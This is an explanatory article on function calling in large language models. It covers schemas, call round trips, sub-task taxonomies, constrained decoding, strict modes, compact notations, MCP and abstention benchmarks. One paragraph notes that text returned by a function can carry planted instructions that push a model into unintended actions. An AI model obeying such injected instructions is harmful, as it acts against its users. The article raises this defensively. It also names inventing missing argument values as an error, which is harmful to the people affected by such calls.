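# Function calling in large language models: choosing, filling, ordering and running calls to external tools

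## What happens when a language model calls a function

Function calling, also known as tool use or tool calling, is the ability of a large language model to ask a surrounding program to run a named function with stated arguments, and to use what comes back. A function is any operation that outside software can run, such as a flight search, a database query or a payment. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability essential for agentic applications, in which a model works through a task by taking actions.

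A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot look up today's fares or buy a ticket. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists the tasks that need a function: taking actions with side effects, getting fresh or external data, producing output in a guaranteed format, and accessing existing systems such as databases. Translation and summarization don't need a function, and for a trivial question the extra round trip can take longer than answering it.

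The term "function calling" is slightly misleading, because the model only writes a short structured text containing a function's name and some arguments. The software around the model, here called the "calling program", reads that text, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input. For a few functions, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the developer only reads the result, but the model still only produces text.

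### One round trip

Take a single question about the weather in Lisbon. Before anyone asks it, the developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the function. This one follows the format in OpenAI's *Function calling*, slightly shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Forecast for one city on one date",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
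    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City name, e.g. Oslo"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

`city` and `date` are parameters, the named inputs that the function accepts. An argument is the value that a parameter takes in one call. The model receives the function's name, descriptions and types, but never its code. OpenAI inserts the schemas into the system message (the instructions at the head of the model's input) in a syntax that the model was trained on, and bills them as input.

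The calling program now sends the schema together with the user's question: "What will the weather be in Lisbon on 3 March?" The model could answer in prose. If it calls the function instead, its output looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Lisbon\", \"date\": \"2027-03-03\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the program has to parse before it can use them. The user never gave a year, so the model had to infer it, which it can do reliably only if the developer has put today's date in the input.

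The program finds its own `get_weather` code, runs it and wraps up what comes back:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "17 degrees, light rain"
}
```

It then sends the model a second request containing the original question, the model's call and this result. The model replies in an ordinary sentence that Lisbon can expect 17 degrees and light rain on 3 March.

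Other companies use different field names for the same exchange. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call is a `tool_use` block with an `id`, a `name` and an `input`, and the result carries the matching `tool_use_id`. If the model requests the weather in two cities at once, the identifier shows which city a result of "17 degrees" belongs to. If a call fails, the program returns the error message as the result, with a flag that marks it as an error, and the model can try again or tell the user.

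For longer tasks, the program repeats this exchange. It runs the model's calls and sends the results back in a new request, until the model produces an output without a call. The program does not have to run every call the model writes. It can check the arguments first, reject the call, or let a person decide whether to run it.

### Steps and turns

The terms "turn" and "step" often cause confusion. Google's *Thought signatures* defines a turn as everything from a user's message to the model's final answer, which contains no call. It defines a step as one model output within a turn, together with any results the program returns to the model.

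In Google's example, a user asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is late, a taxi two hours before departure. The model first calls `check_flight`, which returns a delay and a departure time of 12 PM. It then calls `book_taxi` with the time 10 AM. Once the booking succeeds, the model tells the user that the taxi is booked. These three steps make up one turn because the user sent only one message.

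Anthropic's format places function results in messages with the user's role, although no human typed them, so counting messages by sender gives the wrong number of turns. Google avoids this by counting a turn from the latest user message that is not a function result. Other documentation uses "turn" more loosely. OpenAI describes a model that calls several functions "in a single turn", meaning one model response, and even in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the program returns a result in "a subsequent turn". A "multi-turn" test may therefore involve several user messages, or one user message and several rounds of calls.

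### A travel request, taken apart

A longer request brings out most of the difficulties:

> Find flights from Oslo to Lisbon on 3 March, check the weather in both cities that day, and book the cheapest flight if it costs under 200 euros.

The calling program offers three functions: `search_flights(origin, destination, date)`, `get_weather(city, date)` and `book_flight(flight_id, passenger_name)`.

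Function-name detection means working out which functions a request needs, without yet filling in their arguments. This request needs all three functions, including two calls to `get_weather`. No function finds the cheapest fare or compares it with 200 euros, so the model has to do both by reading the search result.

Slot filling is the search for the right value for each parameter, and the values come from different places:

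| Call | Where the arguments come from |
|---|---|
| `search_flights` | The request states origin, destination and date |
| `get_weather`, first call | Oslo, from "both cities"; the date, from "that day" |
| `get_weather`, second call | Lisbon and the same date, in the same way |
| `book_flight` | `flight_id` from the search result; `passenger_name` from nowhere |

The last cell is easy to get wrong because the user has not said who is flying. If the model makes up a plausible name, the call is still well-formed, and the program buys a ticket for a person who may not exist. The model should instead hold back the booking and ask who is flying. Making no call because needed information is missing, or because no available function fits, is called abstention.

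Order comes next. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write the solution to a request as a graph *G* = (*C*, *E*). *C* is the set of calls, and *E* contains the pair (*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) whenever call *c*ⱼ depends on the result of call *c*ᵢ. Let *c*₁ be the flight search, *c*₂ and *c*₃ the two weather checks and *c*₄ the booking. Then

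*C* = {*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄} and *E* = {(*c*₁, *c*₄)}.

The search and both weather checks do not depend on the results of other calls, so the model can issue all three together as parallel calls. The booking must wait for the search because it is a nested call, which takes an argument from the output of an earlier call. It does not depend on the weather checks, since the user asked for the forecast but did not make the purchase conditional on it.

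In the same notation, the arguments of a dependent call are a function of the request *x* and the earlier results *o*, so for the booking *a*₄ = φ(*x*, *o*₁). Computing φ can require reasoning. In Google's example, the 10 AM taxi time appears in no result, and the model gets it by subtracting two hours from noon. But the passenger's name is in neither *x* nor *o*₁, and the model can't infer it from them. The graph is also not fully known at the start, because the model doesn't make the booking call *c*₄ if the cheapest flight costs 210 euros.

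In the first step of a sensible run, the model issues the search and the two weather calls, and the program returns three results. Suppose the cheapest flight costs 164 euros. In the second step, the model outputs the fare, the two forecasts and a request for the passenger's name, which ends the turn. The user's reply opens a second turn, in which the model calls `book_flight` and, after the confirmation comes back, outputs a message that the ticket is booked. The model could also have requested the name at the outset, but searching first makes the request unnecessary if the fare is above 200 euros.

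### Seven sub-tasks and a muddle of names

The most explicit list of sub-tasks comes from IBM. Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Granite-Function Calling Model*, divided function calling into seven tasks so that they could train a model on each. Applied to the travel request, they look like this:

| Task | What the model has to produce | In the travel request |
|---|---|---|
| Nested function calling | A sequence in which one function's output is an input to the next | `search_flights`, then `book_flight` with the `flight_id` found |
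| Function chaining | Several functions in sequence, with no need to pass data between them | `search_flights`, then `get_weather` |
| Parallel functions | The same function several times, with different arguments | `get_weather` for Oslo and for Lisbon |
| Next-best function | One function name, chosen after seeing a partial sequence | `book_flight`, after the search and weather calls |
| Function-name detection | The sequence of names, without arguments | `search_flights`, `get_weather` twice, `book_flight` |
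| Parameter-value pair detection | Every parameter whose value is in the request or conversation | Oslo, Lisbon, 3 March, but no passenger name |
| Response generation | Ordinary text: an answer or a clarifying question | "Who is travelling?" |

The table has no separate row for abstention, but two of the tasks include it. In function-name detection, the model is instructed to output a special marker if no function is relevant. For parameter-value pairs, it is instructed to fill only the arguments whose values the user has supplied, so the correct output leaves `passenger_name` empty.

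The paper's definition of chaining is odd. In its example, a user wants a provider in San Francisco, the weather there on 3 March and a haircut appointment that day. The expected output is three calls in that order, but every argument comes straight from the request, and the order just follows the user's sentence. In the stricter sense, function chaining means calling several functions in an order that the task requires. Nested calls are chains in which data passes from one call to the next.

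The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark by Patil and colleagues, uses different categories. *ToolACE-DEV* (2025) describes its "multiple" category as a single call that the model must choose from two to four functions, so "multiple" refers to the number of functions available rather than the number of calls. Popescu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the odds of rolling sixes, and the model has to choose a probability function over a weather function. The "parallel" category requires several independent calls, such as one to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and another to play Maroon 5 for 15. The "parallel multiple" category offers several functions and requires several calls.

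*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reads "parallel" as repeated calls to one function, which agrees with IBM's usage. Google's guide is broader and counts any set of functions called together as parallel, while calls in sequence are "compositional". For Popescu and colleagues "compositional" covers every solution with more than one call, parallel ones included. The same piece of the travel request can therefore go by several names:

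| Part of the request | Abdelaziz and colleagues | Berkeley single-turn categories | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight search alone, with all three functions on offer | no special name | multiple | no special name |
| Two weather checks, with only `get_weather` on offer | parallel | parallel | parallel |
| The search and both weather checks | chaining and parallel | parallel multiple | parallel |
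| The booking, after the search | nested | no category | compositional |

People who work with the leaderboard also get this wrong. NVIDIA's product documentation page *BFCL Evaluation Type* explains "multiple" as several function calls in sequence, and *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) treats the category as a test of multi-call accuracy. This mistake can lead readers to badly misjudge a model. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned, got 87.0% on "multiple" and 2.5% on "parallel". Someone who misunderstood the category would take the first score as evidence that the model can manage several calls, when the second suggests that it rarely can.

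### From slot filling to function calling

Dialogue systems that predate large language models, built for jobs like booking a flight, commonly split the problem in two. Intent detection sorted the user's sentence into one of a list of purposes, and slot filling picked out the words that supplied the details, such as Oslo as the origin and Lisbon as the destination. Abdelaziz and colleagues still use "slot", "parameter" and "argument" interchangeably, and they took much of their training data from older dialogue and language-understanding datasets, including ATIS, a collection of queries about air travel. In function calling, the list of purposes instead arrives as text with the request, so a developer can add a function by describing it.

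Function calling also grew out of attempts to make up for what language models cannot do alone. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace these attempts from systems such as LaMDA, a dialogue model with a calculator and a translator, to two methods that shaped later work, ReAct and Toolformer. Without changing the model's weights, ReAct uses a prompt to produce a loop of thought, action and observation, in which the model reasons in text, names an action, reads the result and continues. Toolformer changes the weights by training the model on text into which the model itself has inserted calls, so that it learns when and how to make them. Prompting was flexible, but it was slow and often failed on long sequences of actions. Hu and colleagues give this as the main reason for the later shift towards training.

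Function calling became a standard product feature on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to answer with JSON that fits the function's signature. A developer could describe `send_email(to, body)` and have the model turn "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of ReAct. It helped developers because a model working from a prompt alone could write its action in any number of ways, and the program had to extract the function name from the prose.

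In the announcement, OpenAI also warned that text returned by a function can contain instructions, a risk that applies to the travel example. Someone had already demonstrated that such text could lead a model to take unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as a purchase.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now document essentially the same loop. The Model Context Protocol, a later standard through which outside services publish their functions, changes who writes the schemas but not the loop. Models improved quickly at single calls, and by 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, dynamic decision-making and reasoning over long tasks remained open challenges.

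## Describing functions to the model and getting a well-formed call back

The model never receives the code behind `search_flights`, so the schema has to contain everything it needs to call the function properly. A developer in a hurry might write this, in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing JSON data:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Searches flights.",
  "parameters": {
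    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string"},
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

This is valid, but it leaves too much open. Oslo could go in as "Oslo", "OSL" or "Oslo, Norway", and 3 March as "03/03" or "March 3". Nothing shows whether the results include prices. The schema has no list of required fields, so a call without a date would fit it. A more precise version, with a cabin class added, closes these gaps:

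```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Find one-way flights between two airports on one date. Returns a flight_id, departure time and total price in euros for each flight. Use it before book_flight, which needs a flight_id. It does not reserve seats.",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code, e.g. OSL"},
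      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code, e.g. LIS"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure date as YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "cabin": {
        "type": ["string", "null"],
        "enum": ["economy", "business", null],
        "description": "Null if the user has not named a cabin"
      }
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "cabin"],
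    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model picks a function by writing its name, and the name's wording can bias that choice. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each function. Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version adds which exchanges are covered, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, when to use the function, and that it returns nothing else about the company. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this advice, but OpenAI has a similar rule of thumb. Its "intern test" is whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model is given.

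Types and allowed values limit what the model can write. The `enum` list above allows only two cabins and null. OpenAI also recommends choosing parameters that rule out contradictory calls. For instance, a light switch function with separate `on` and `off` parameters permits a call that sets both to true.

OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the calling program already has. If the traveller has logged in, for example, the function description can omit the passenger's name and the program can add it to the booking itself. This would remove the risk of the model inventing a passenger. For inputs with a tricky format, Anthropic lets developers attach sample calls. Simple ones add about 20 to 50 tokens each. OpenAI also suggests examples, but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models.

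### From schema to text and back

A model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the schema has to be converted into text. For open models, a chat template does this. It is a short script, supplied with the model, that arranges the messages and functions in the format used in training and separates the parts with special markers. Anthropic publishes an outline of its own format, which starts with a sentence about the available tools, then adds formatting instructions, the functions in JSON Schema and the developer's system prompt.

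The model also returns its call as text. In a common format, the model writes an opening marker that contains the function's name, then the arguments as JSON, then a closing marker. A parser finds the markers, extracts the text between them and builds the object that the program receives. Model families use different markers and layouts, and some write calls as Python-style code, so each needs its own parser.

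A capable model can appear unable to call functions if the template or parser doesn't match it. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) had this problem when comparing 16 models in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. Their parser for Google's Gemma 3 models could not properly read the output. Velvet-14B, an Italian model, had reportedly been trained for function calling, but they could not find out what format it used, and two plausible parsers failed. Such a model may score low only because the parser could not read its calls. The same fault can raise its score on the Berkeley benchmark's tests of abstention, which only check that no call came out.

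Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, describe two smaller mismatches that would have reduced the scores of whole test runs to zero. Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek model put their reasoning before the call, which the parser treated as malformed text. Llama 4 Scout wrapped its calls in Markdown code fences. Kutschka and Geiger fixed both problems by changing only the parser. Because a score near zero can come from the parser, it makes sense to read some raw output before blaming the model.

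### Blocking tokens that would break the format

A matching parser still cannot repair a missing bracket or a number written as a word. Constrained decoding prevents such errors while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes a score *z*, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Take a reduced schema whose only field is `cabin`, with "economy" and "business" as the allowed values. The software first compiles it into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid text and nothing else:

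```
call  ::= '{"cabin": "' cabin '"}'
cabin ::= 'economy' | 'business'
```

At the start, valid text can only begin with an opening brace, so the software blocks a token such as "Sure". A few tokens later the output is `{"cabin": "`, and only the beginnings of the two cabin names may follow. Suppose the user asked for first class, and that three tokens have made-up logits of 3, 2 and 1, with all others negligible:

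| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit after masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `first` | 3 | 67% | −∞ | 0% |
| `economy` | 2 | 24% | 2 | 73% |
| `business` | 1 | 9% | 1 | 27% |

The software sets the logit of `first` to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The probabilities of the two valid tokens keep their ratio of about 2.7 to 1. If the model then picks `economy`, the grammar allows only the closing quotation mark and brace next, and the finished call is well-formed but searches for the wrong cabin.

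Real schemas nest objects inside objects, so the software also has to keep track of which ones are still open. Checking the whole vocabulary against the grammar at every step is slow, since Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by checking most tokens in advance, which is possible because their validity depends only on the current position in the grammar. With a general JSON grammar, the validity of only 1,134 tokens also depended on the surrounding structure, and further analysis cut that to 120. Together with other optimisations, this reduced the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds per token to 0.018. The processor also prepares the mask while the graphics chip runs the model. For a single request to Llama 3.1 8B with a JSON schema, the time per output token rose only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds. The share of syntactically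 correct function-calling outputs rose from 62% to 100%.

Enforcing a grammar is harder with agents because the model must also be able to write ordinary text, and the available functions change from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that names a function, then enforces that function's grammar only while the model writes the arguments. To save time, the software stores fragments of grammars instead of whole ones. When each of 100 requests drew 500 functions at random from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but 95.6% of the fragments did. In a separate test on conversations with function calls, preparing the grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

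### What strict modes guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic offer constrained decoding as a setting, `"strict": true`. OpenAI rejects a strict schema unless it marks every field as required and forbids additional ones, which is why the schema above makes `cabin` required but allows null. If the developer leaves the setting out, OpenAI's Responses API converts the schema to strict form if it can and otherwise falls back to best effort, while the older Chat Completions interface stays non-strict, so the same schema may be enforced in only one of them. Strict mode also doesn't apply when a fine-tuned model makes several calls at once.

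Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the function name is one of those on offer. Without strict mode, the model might give the number of passengers as "two" or "2" where the booking system needs the integer 2. Anthropic's examples leave optional fields out of the `required` list, so the model can omit them instead of filling them with null. The company keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use and warns developers not to put protected health information in them. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes the same feature for Claude models on Google's platform. OpenAI and Anthropic both support only part of JSON Schema, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* notes for its own models, so the calling program has to check any rule outside that part.

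Strict mode removes the need to check a call for wrong types and missing fields, but not for wrong values, although Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among its benefits. A search for 30 March instead of 3 March passes every check in the schema. Strict mode can also hide an error. If `book_flight` requires a passenger name and the user has not given one, an unconstrained model might leave the field out, and the program would detect the omission. Under a strict schema, a model that has started the call cannot finish it without writing a name, even if it has to invent one. The developer can avoid this by allowing null in that field.

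Li and colleagues measured form and correctness separately on the Berkeley benchmark:

| Model | Valid schema, unconstrained | Correct call, unconstrained | Valid schema, constrained | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

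The gains are large, but between 14% and 67% of the constrained calls were still wrong. For the 3B model, about 81% of the well-formed calls were correct without the constraint and 78% with it. Masking therefore fixed the format of many calls that would have been malformed, and these were correct about as often as the rest. Without the constraint, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model, apparently because it broke the format more often, so its unconstrained score is a poor measure of how well it chooses functions and arguments.

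### Small models without a safety net

Without a grammar to constrain them, very small models can have trouble producing JSON at all. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five open models with fewer than two billion parameters, which might run on a cheap single-board computer. Each of their 100 prompts named the function and spelled out every argument, so the model only had to copy them into a JSON object. They ran each model on every prompt twice, once choosing the most likely token at every step and once sampling at random, for 1,000 outputs in total.

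Only five outputs were valid JSON without changes. A recovery step, which removed code fences and kept everything from the first brace to the last, extracted valid JSON from many more. With this step, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 79% of the calls right with sampling and 75% without. Three of the five models never exceeded 7%. In about nine in ten failures, the recovery step could not extract any JSON from the output. (The paper's text gives 588 of 658 failures, but its results table implies 688 of 732.) Only three calls failed because of a wrong value. Without sampling, Qwen2.5-1.5B made every calculator, email and to-do call correctly but failed all 20 weather calls on formatting alone, a difference that an average score would not show.

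The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Shahriar and Mastoi used neither chat templates nor constrained decoding. Their results therefore show how much these two techniques normally contribute, and are a poor guide to what small models can achieve with them. Judging from the 1B Llama model in the table above, a grammar would probably make the calls well-formed but leave many of them wrong.

### Shorter notations than JSON

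JSON repeats every field name for every record and surrounds it with quotation marks, and developers pay for those tokens. Kutschka and Geiger tested two more compact notations, TOON and TRON. This is how two flights look in each:

```
JSON   {"flights": [{"flight_id": "A12", "price": 164},
                    {"flight_id": "B40", "price": 210}]}

TOON   flights[2]{flight_id,price}:
         A12,164
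         B40,210

TRON   class A: flight_id,price
       {"flights":[A("A12",164),A("B40",210)]}
```

The experiments covered five configurations of open models on four benchmarks, with instructions and worked examples of a new notation in the prompt. In one condition, schemas and results used the new notation, but the model wrote its calls in JSON. In the other, the calls used the new notation too.

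With calls still in JSON, TRON saved up to 27% of tokens, averaged over the benchmarks, and accuracy fell by at most 14 percentage points. TOON saved up to 18% and cost up to 9 points. On this basis they call TRON a "drop-in replacement" for JSON in that condition, provided there are enough similar functions. The separate scores on the Berkeley benchmark are much less reassuring:

| Accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark, calls still in JSON | JSON | TOON | TRON |
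|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

TRON lowered accuracy by 27 to 44 points in each of three configurations. The averages hide these drops partly because no configuration passed 10% of the tasks in another benchmark, MCP-Universe, even with JSON, so accuracy there had little room to fall.

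The 27% saving is also suspect. It comes from Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, the configuration that lost the most accuracy, and over half of it comes from a 60% drop in tokens on the Berkeley benchmark. TRON increased the token count on that benchmark for the other four configurations, because its class definitions used more tokens than they saved when a task had only a few functions. The 60% drop more likely came from the model writing much shorter answers, many of them wrong.

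Results were mostly worse when the models had to write calls in the new notation. On tasks that needed several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In longer tasks, the models tried again after each call that the parser couldn't read, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on used 8% more tokens with TOON and 11% more with TRON than with JSON. But on a benchmark with long, wordy schemas, Mistral Small rose from 8% to 25% with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that the models' heavy exposure to JSON in training explains most of the losses. They did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better. For now, a developer could try TRON for long lists of similar functions, but should measure accuracy on the actual task and keep the calls in JSON.

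### The Model Context Protocol

The examples so far assume that the developer writes every schema. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, lets the people who run a service publish the schemas themselves. An airline could set up an MCP server that offers `search_flights` and `book_flight`. The calling program, the client, requests the functions' names, descriptions and parameters from the server. When the model writes a call, the program forwards it to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. The two sides exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a JSON format for calling functions on another machine, and a separate transport layer defines how the messages travel. Servers can also offer resources, which supply background information, and prompts, which are reusable templates.

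MCP standardises the connection between the program and the server but does not change the exchange between the program and the model. The program must still turn the descriptions into text, the model must choose a function and fill in its arguments, and a parser must read the call. In Kutschka and Geiger's experiments, the program also had to convert TOON and TRON calls back into JSON, because JSON-RPC accepts only JSON.

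A developer who connects to someone else's server also gives up control over the wording of the function descriptions. If the airline describes its function as "Searches flights.", every program that connects passes that description to its model unless the program's developer rewrites it first.

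## Choosing the right function, or none

A valid schema and a matching parser make a call possible, but the model still has to pick the right function, and sometimes the right choice is none of them. Function-name detection therefore has three possible outcomes: the model calls one or more of the listed functions, answers from its own knowledge, or replies that no listed function can do the job. (If a function fits but the user has left out a value, the model should ask for it.)

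Suppose the travel system gains a fourth function, `search_flight_status(flight_number, date)`, which returns the departure time and any delay for one known flight. Its name is very close to `search_flights`, which finds flights to buy.

| User's message | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| "Find flights from Oslo to Lisbon on 3 March" | Call `search_flights` |
| "Is flight AA100 late today?" | Call `search_flight_status` |
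| "Which country is Lisbon in?" | Answer directly |
| "Reserve a hotel room in Lisbon" | Reply that no function books hotels |

"When does the Lisbon flight leave tomorrow?" is harder to match to a function. A traveller with a ticket wants the flight's status, while someone still shopping wants to search for flights, and only the earlier conversation shows which one is asking. Good function descriptions help, for example by stating that `search_flights` does not report delays. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

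Neither of the last two rows of the table should produce a call, but for different reasons. The question about Lisbon needs no function, while the hotel request needs one that does not exist. A common safeguard is to hold back a call when the model is uncertain. This can miss the hotel case because, as *T-Lens* (2026) points out, a model may be confident that it needs a function when none on offer fits. The T-Lens method therefore also looks for poor fit in the model's internal activity, using the contrast between words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" and their opposites. MetaTool, a benchmark that Huang, Shi and colleagues released in 2023, had already separated the question of whether to use a function from that of which one to use.

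### Forcing, forbidding or leaving open a call

The calling program can limit the model's choice, usually through a setting called `tool_choice`. With `auto`, the model may call a function or answer in prose. With `required`, it must make a call, and with `none`, it cannot make one. Many interfaces also accept the name of a single function that the model must call.

Forcing a call with `required` makes sense when one is certain to be needed, as on a web page where every message is a flight search. But the model can then no longer abstain, so the request for a hotel room would produce a well-formed call to some flight function. Forbidding calls with `none` is useful once the work is done. After `book_flight` has succeeded, only the confirmation message remains, and `none` prevents a second purchase. An ordinary conversation needs `auto`, because any of the three outcomes could be right for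 the next message.

How well models use that freedom varies enormously. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models 500 requests to describe entities taken from real chat logs, with web search as the only function. Each model answered every request three times: with search forbidden, forced and left open. These are four of the seven, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Forbidden | Forced | Left open | Share searched when left open | Better of the first two |
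|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama searched every time and Mistral never did, so neither varied its behavior with the request. A developer using Mistral for this task would gain 13 points by changing the setting. The setting hardly affects GPT-5.5's average, because searching improved some answers and made others worse. The last column uses the better of two finished answers to each request, which no system can pick in advance. Some of GPT-5.5's gap must also be luck, since Wu and colleagues ran it with random sampling, and picking the better of two noisy scores raises the average.

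Needless searches do make some answers worse, though. Searching improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers where it scored low or middling without search, but worsened 32% of its answers where it already scored high.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found something similar with school-level maths problems. They tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On problems a model could usually solve unaided, offering functions lowered average accuracy from 93.2% to 86.4%. On harder problems, it raised accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. The models made almost as many calls per easy problem (0.53) as per hard one (0.58). Zeng and colleagues apparently sorted the problems by the same unaided scores they used as the baseline, so a second unaided run would probably also have shown a small fall on the easy problems and a small rise on the hard ones.

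*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompting a model to call tools less often gave limited control, and that each call saved on hard tasks greatly reduced accuracy. A simple classifier that took the model's internal state as input was much better at predicting whether a call was necessary. Wu and colleagues also trained such classifiers, which generally predicted the need for a call more accurately than the models' own statements did. The classifiers were less successful at predicting whether a call would help, which also depends on what the function returns. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use them.

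### The whole list or just the next name

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained IBM's Granite model on seven tasks, two of which require only function names as output. In function-name detection, the model lists all the functions to call at once, while in next-function prediction it gives only the next name, or an end marker if no calls remain.

A model that predicts the whole list of functions for the original travel request chooses the booking before the fare is known. Predicting one function at a time avoids this only if the model can read the results of earlier calls. IBM's training prompt includes only the names of those calls, but in a live loop the results are in the model's input, so the model can stop before the booking. The whole list is still useful for showing in advance which functions a task may involve, for example so that a program can ask for permission once.

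Long lists are also hard to get completely right. Suppose the model leaves out one of the two weather checks. The three names it gives are correct, but it needed four, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.75. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.86, but the exact-match score is zero. In 2024, Granite had F1 scores of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.76 on three test sets from the ToolLLM benchmark, but it got the entire sequence right in 63%, 58% and 35% of cases.

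### Testing abstention with functions that don't fit

Researchers usually test abstention by giving a model a request along with functions that cannot serve it, and counting any call as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that on the Berkeley leaderboard's version of this test, leading models were right 80.2% of the time on average and open models 62.5%.

Wrong calls usually go to a function that resembles the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined the errors of three fine-tuned models on 240 such requests. Each model made between 6 and 17 errors, always by calling a function whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when given "Find out about traffic laws in Texas".

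A model that rarely calls anything can also score high on this test. The current version of the leaderboard has 1,124 requests where the model should abstain but only 16 in the matching category where it should make a call, according to the dataset statistics of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. Each of those 16 therefore counts for more than six percentage points of its category. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the scores, lists abstention as a tenth of the overall score, and a model that only wrote prose could get that tenth in full. A broken parser can also raise the abstention score if it fails to detect the model's calls. The abstention score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy on requests that do require a call.

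The leaderboard's irrelevant functions often have little to do with the request, which makes the mismatch easy to notice. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) presents a harder test, using a language model to write questions that are close to a function's subject but that the function cannot answer. For example, a function that looks up student records is paired with a question about a student's grades. The model being tested must choose between calling the function, asking for more information, saying that it cannot answer, and answering directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question needs outside data.

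The open models tested, all from 2024, chose correctly between 43% and 51% of the time. Model size made little difference, with Qwen 2.5 scoring 49% at both 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. xLAM 7B did well on the leaderboard's abstention test, scoring 80%, but did worst of all on this one. Avoiding the call was only half of the task here, and xLAM, like the Qwen models, very rarely responded that it could not answer.

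### More calls, and more wrong ones

Making a model abstain more often can also make it miss calls that users need. If a model calls a function whenever some internal score passes a threshold, raising the threshold reduces both needed and unneeded calls, and lowering it increases both. Training can increase needed calls and reduce unneeded ones only by making the scores better at separating requests that need a call from those that don't.

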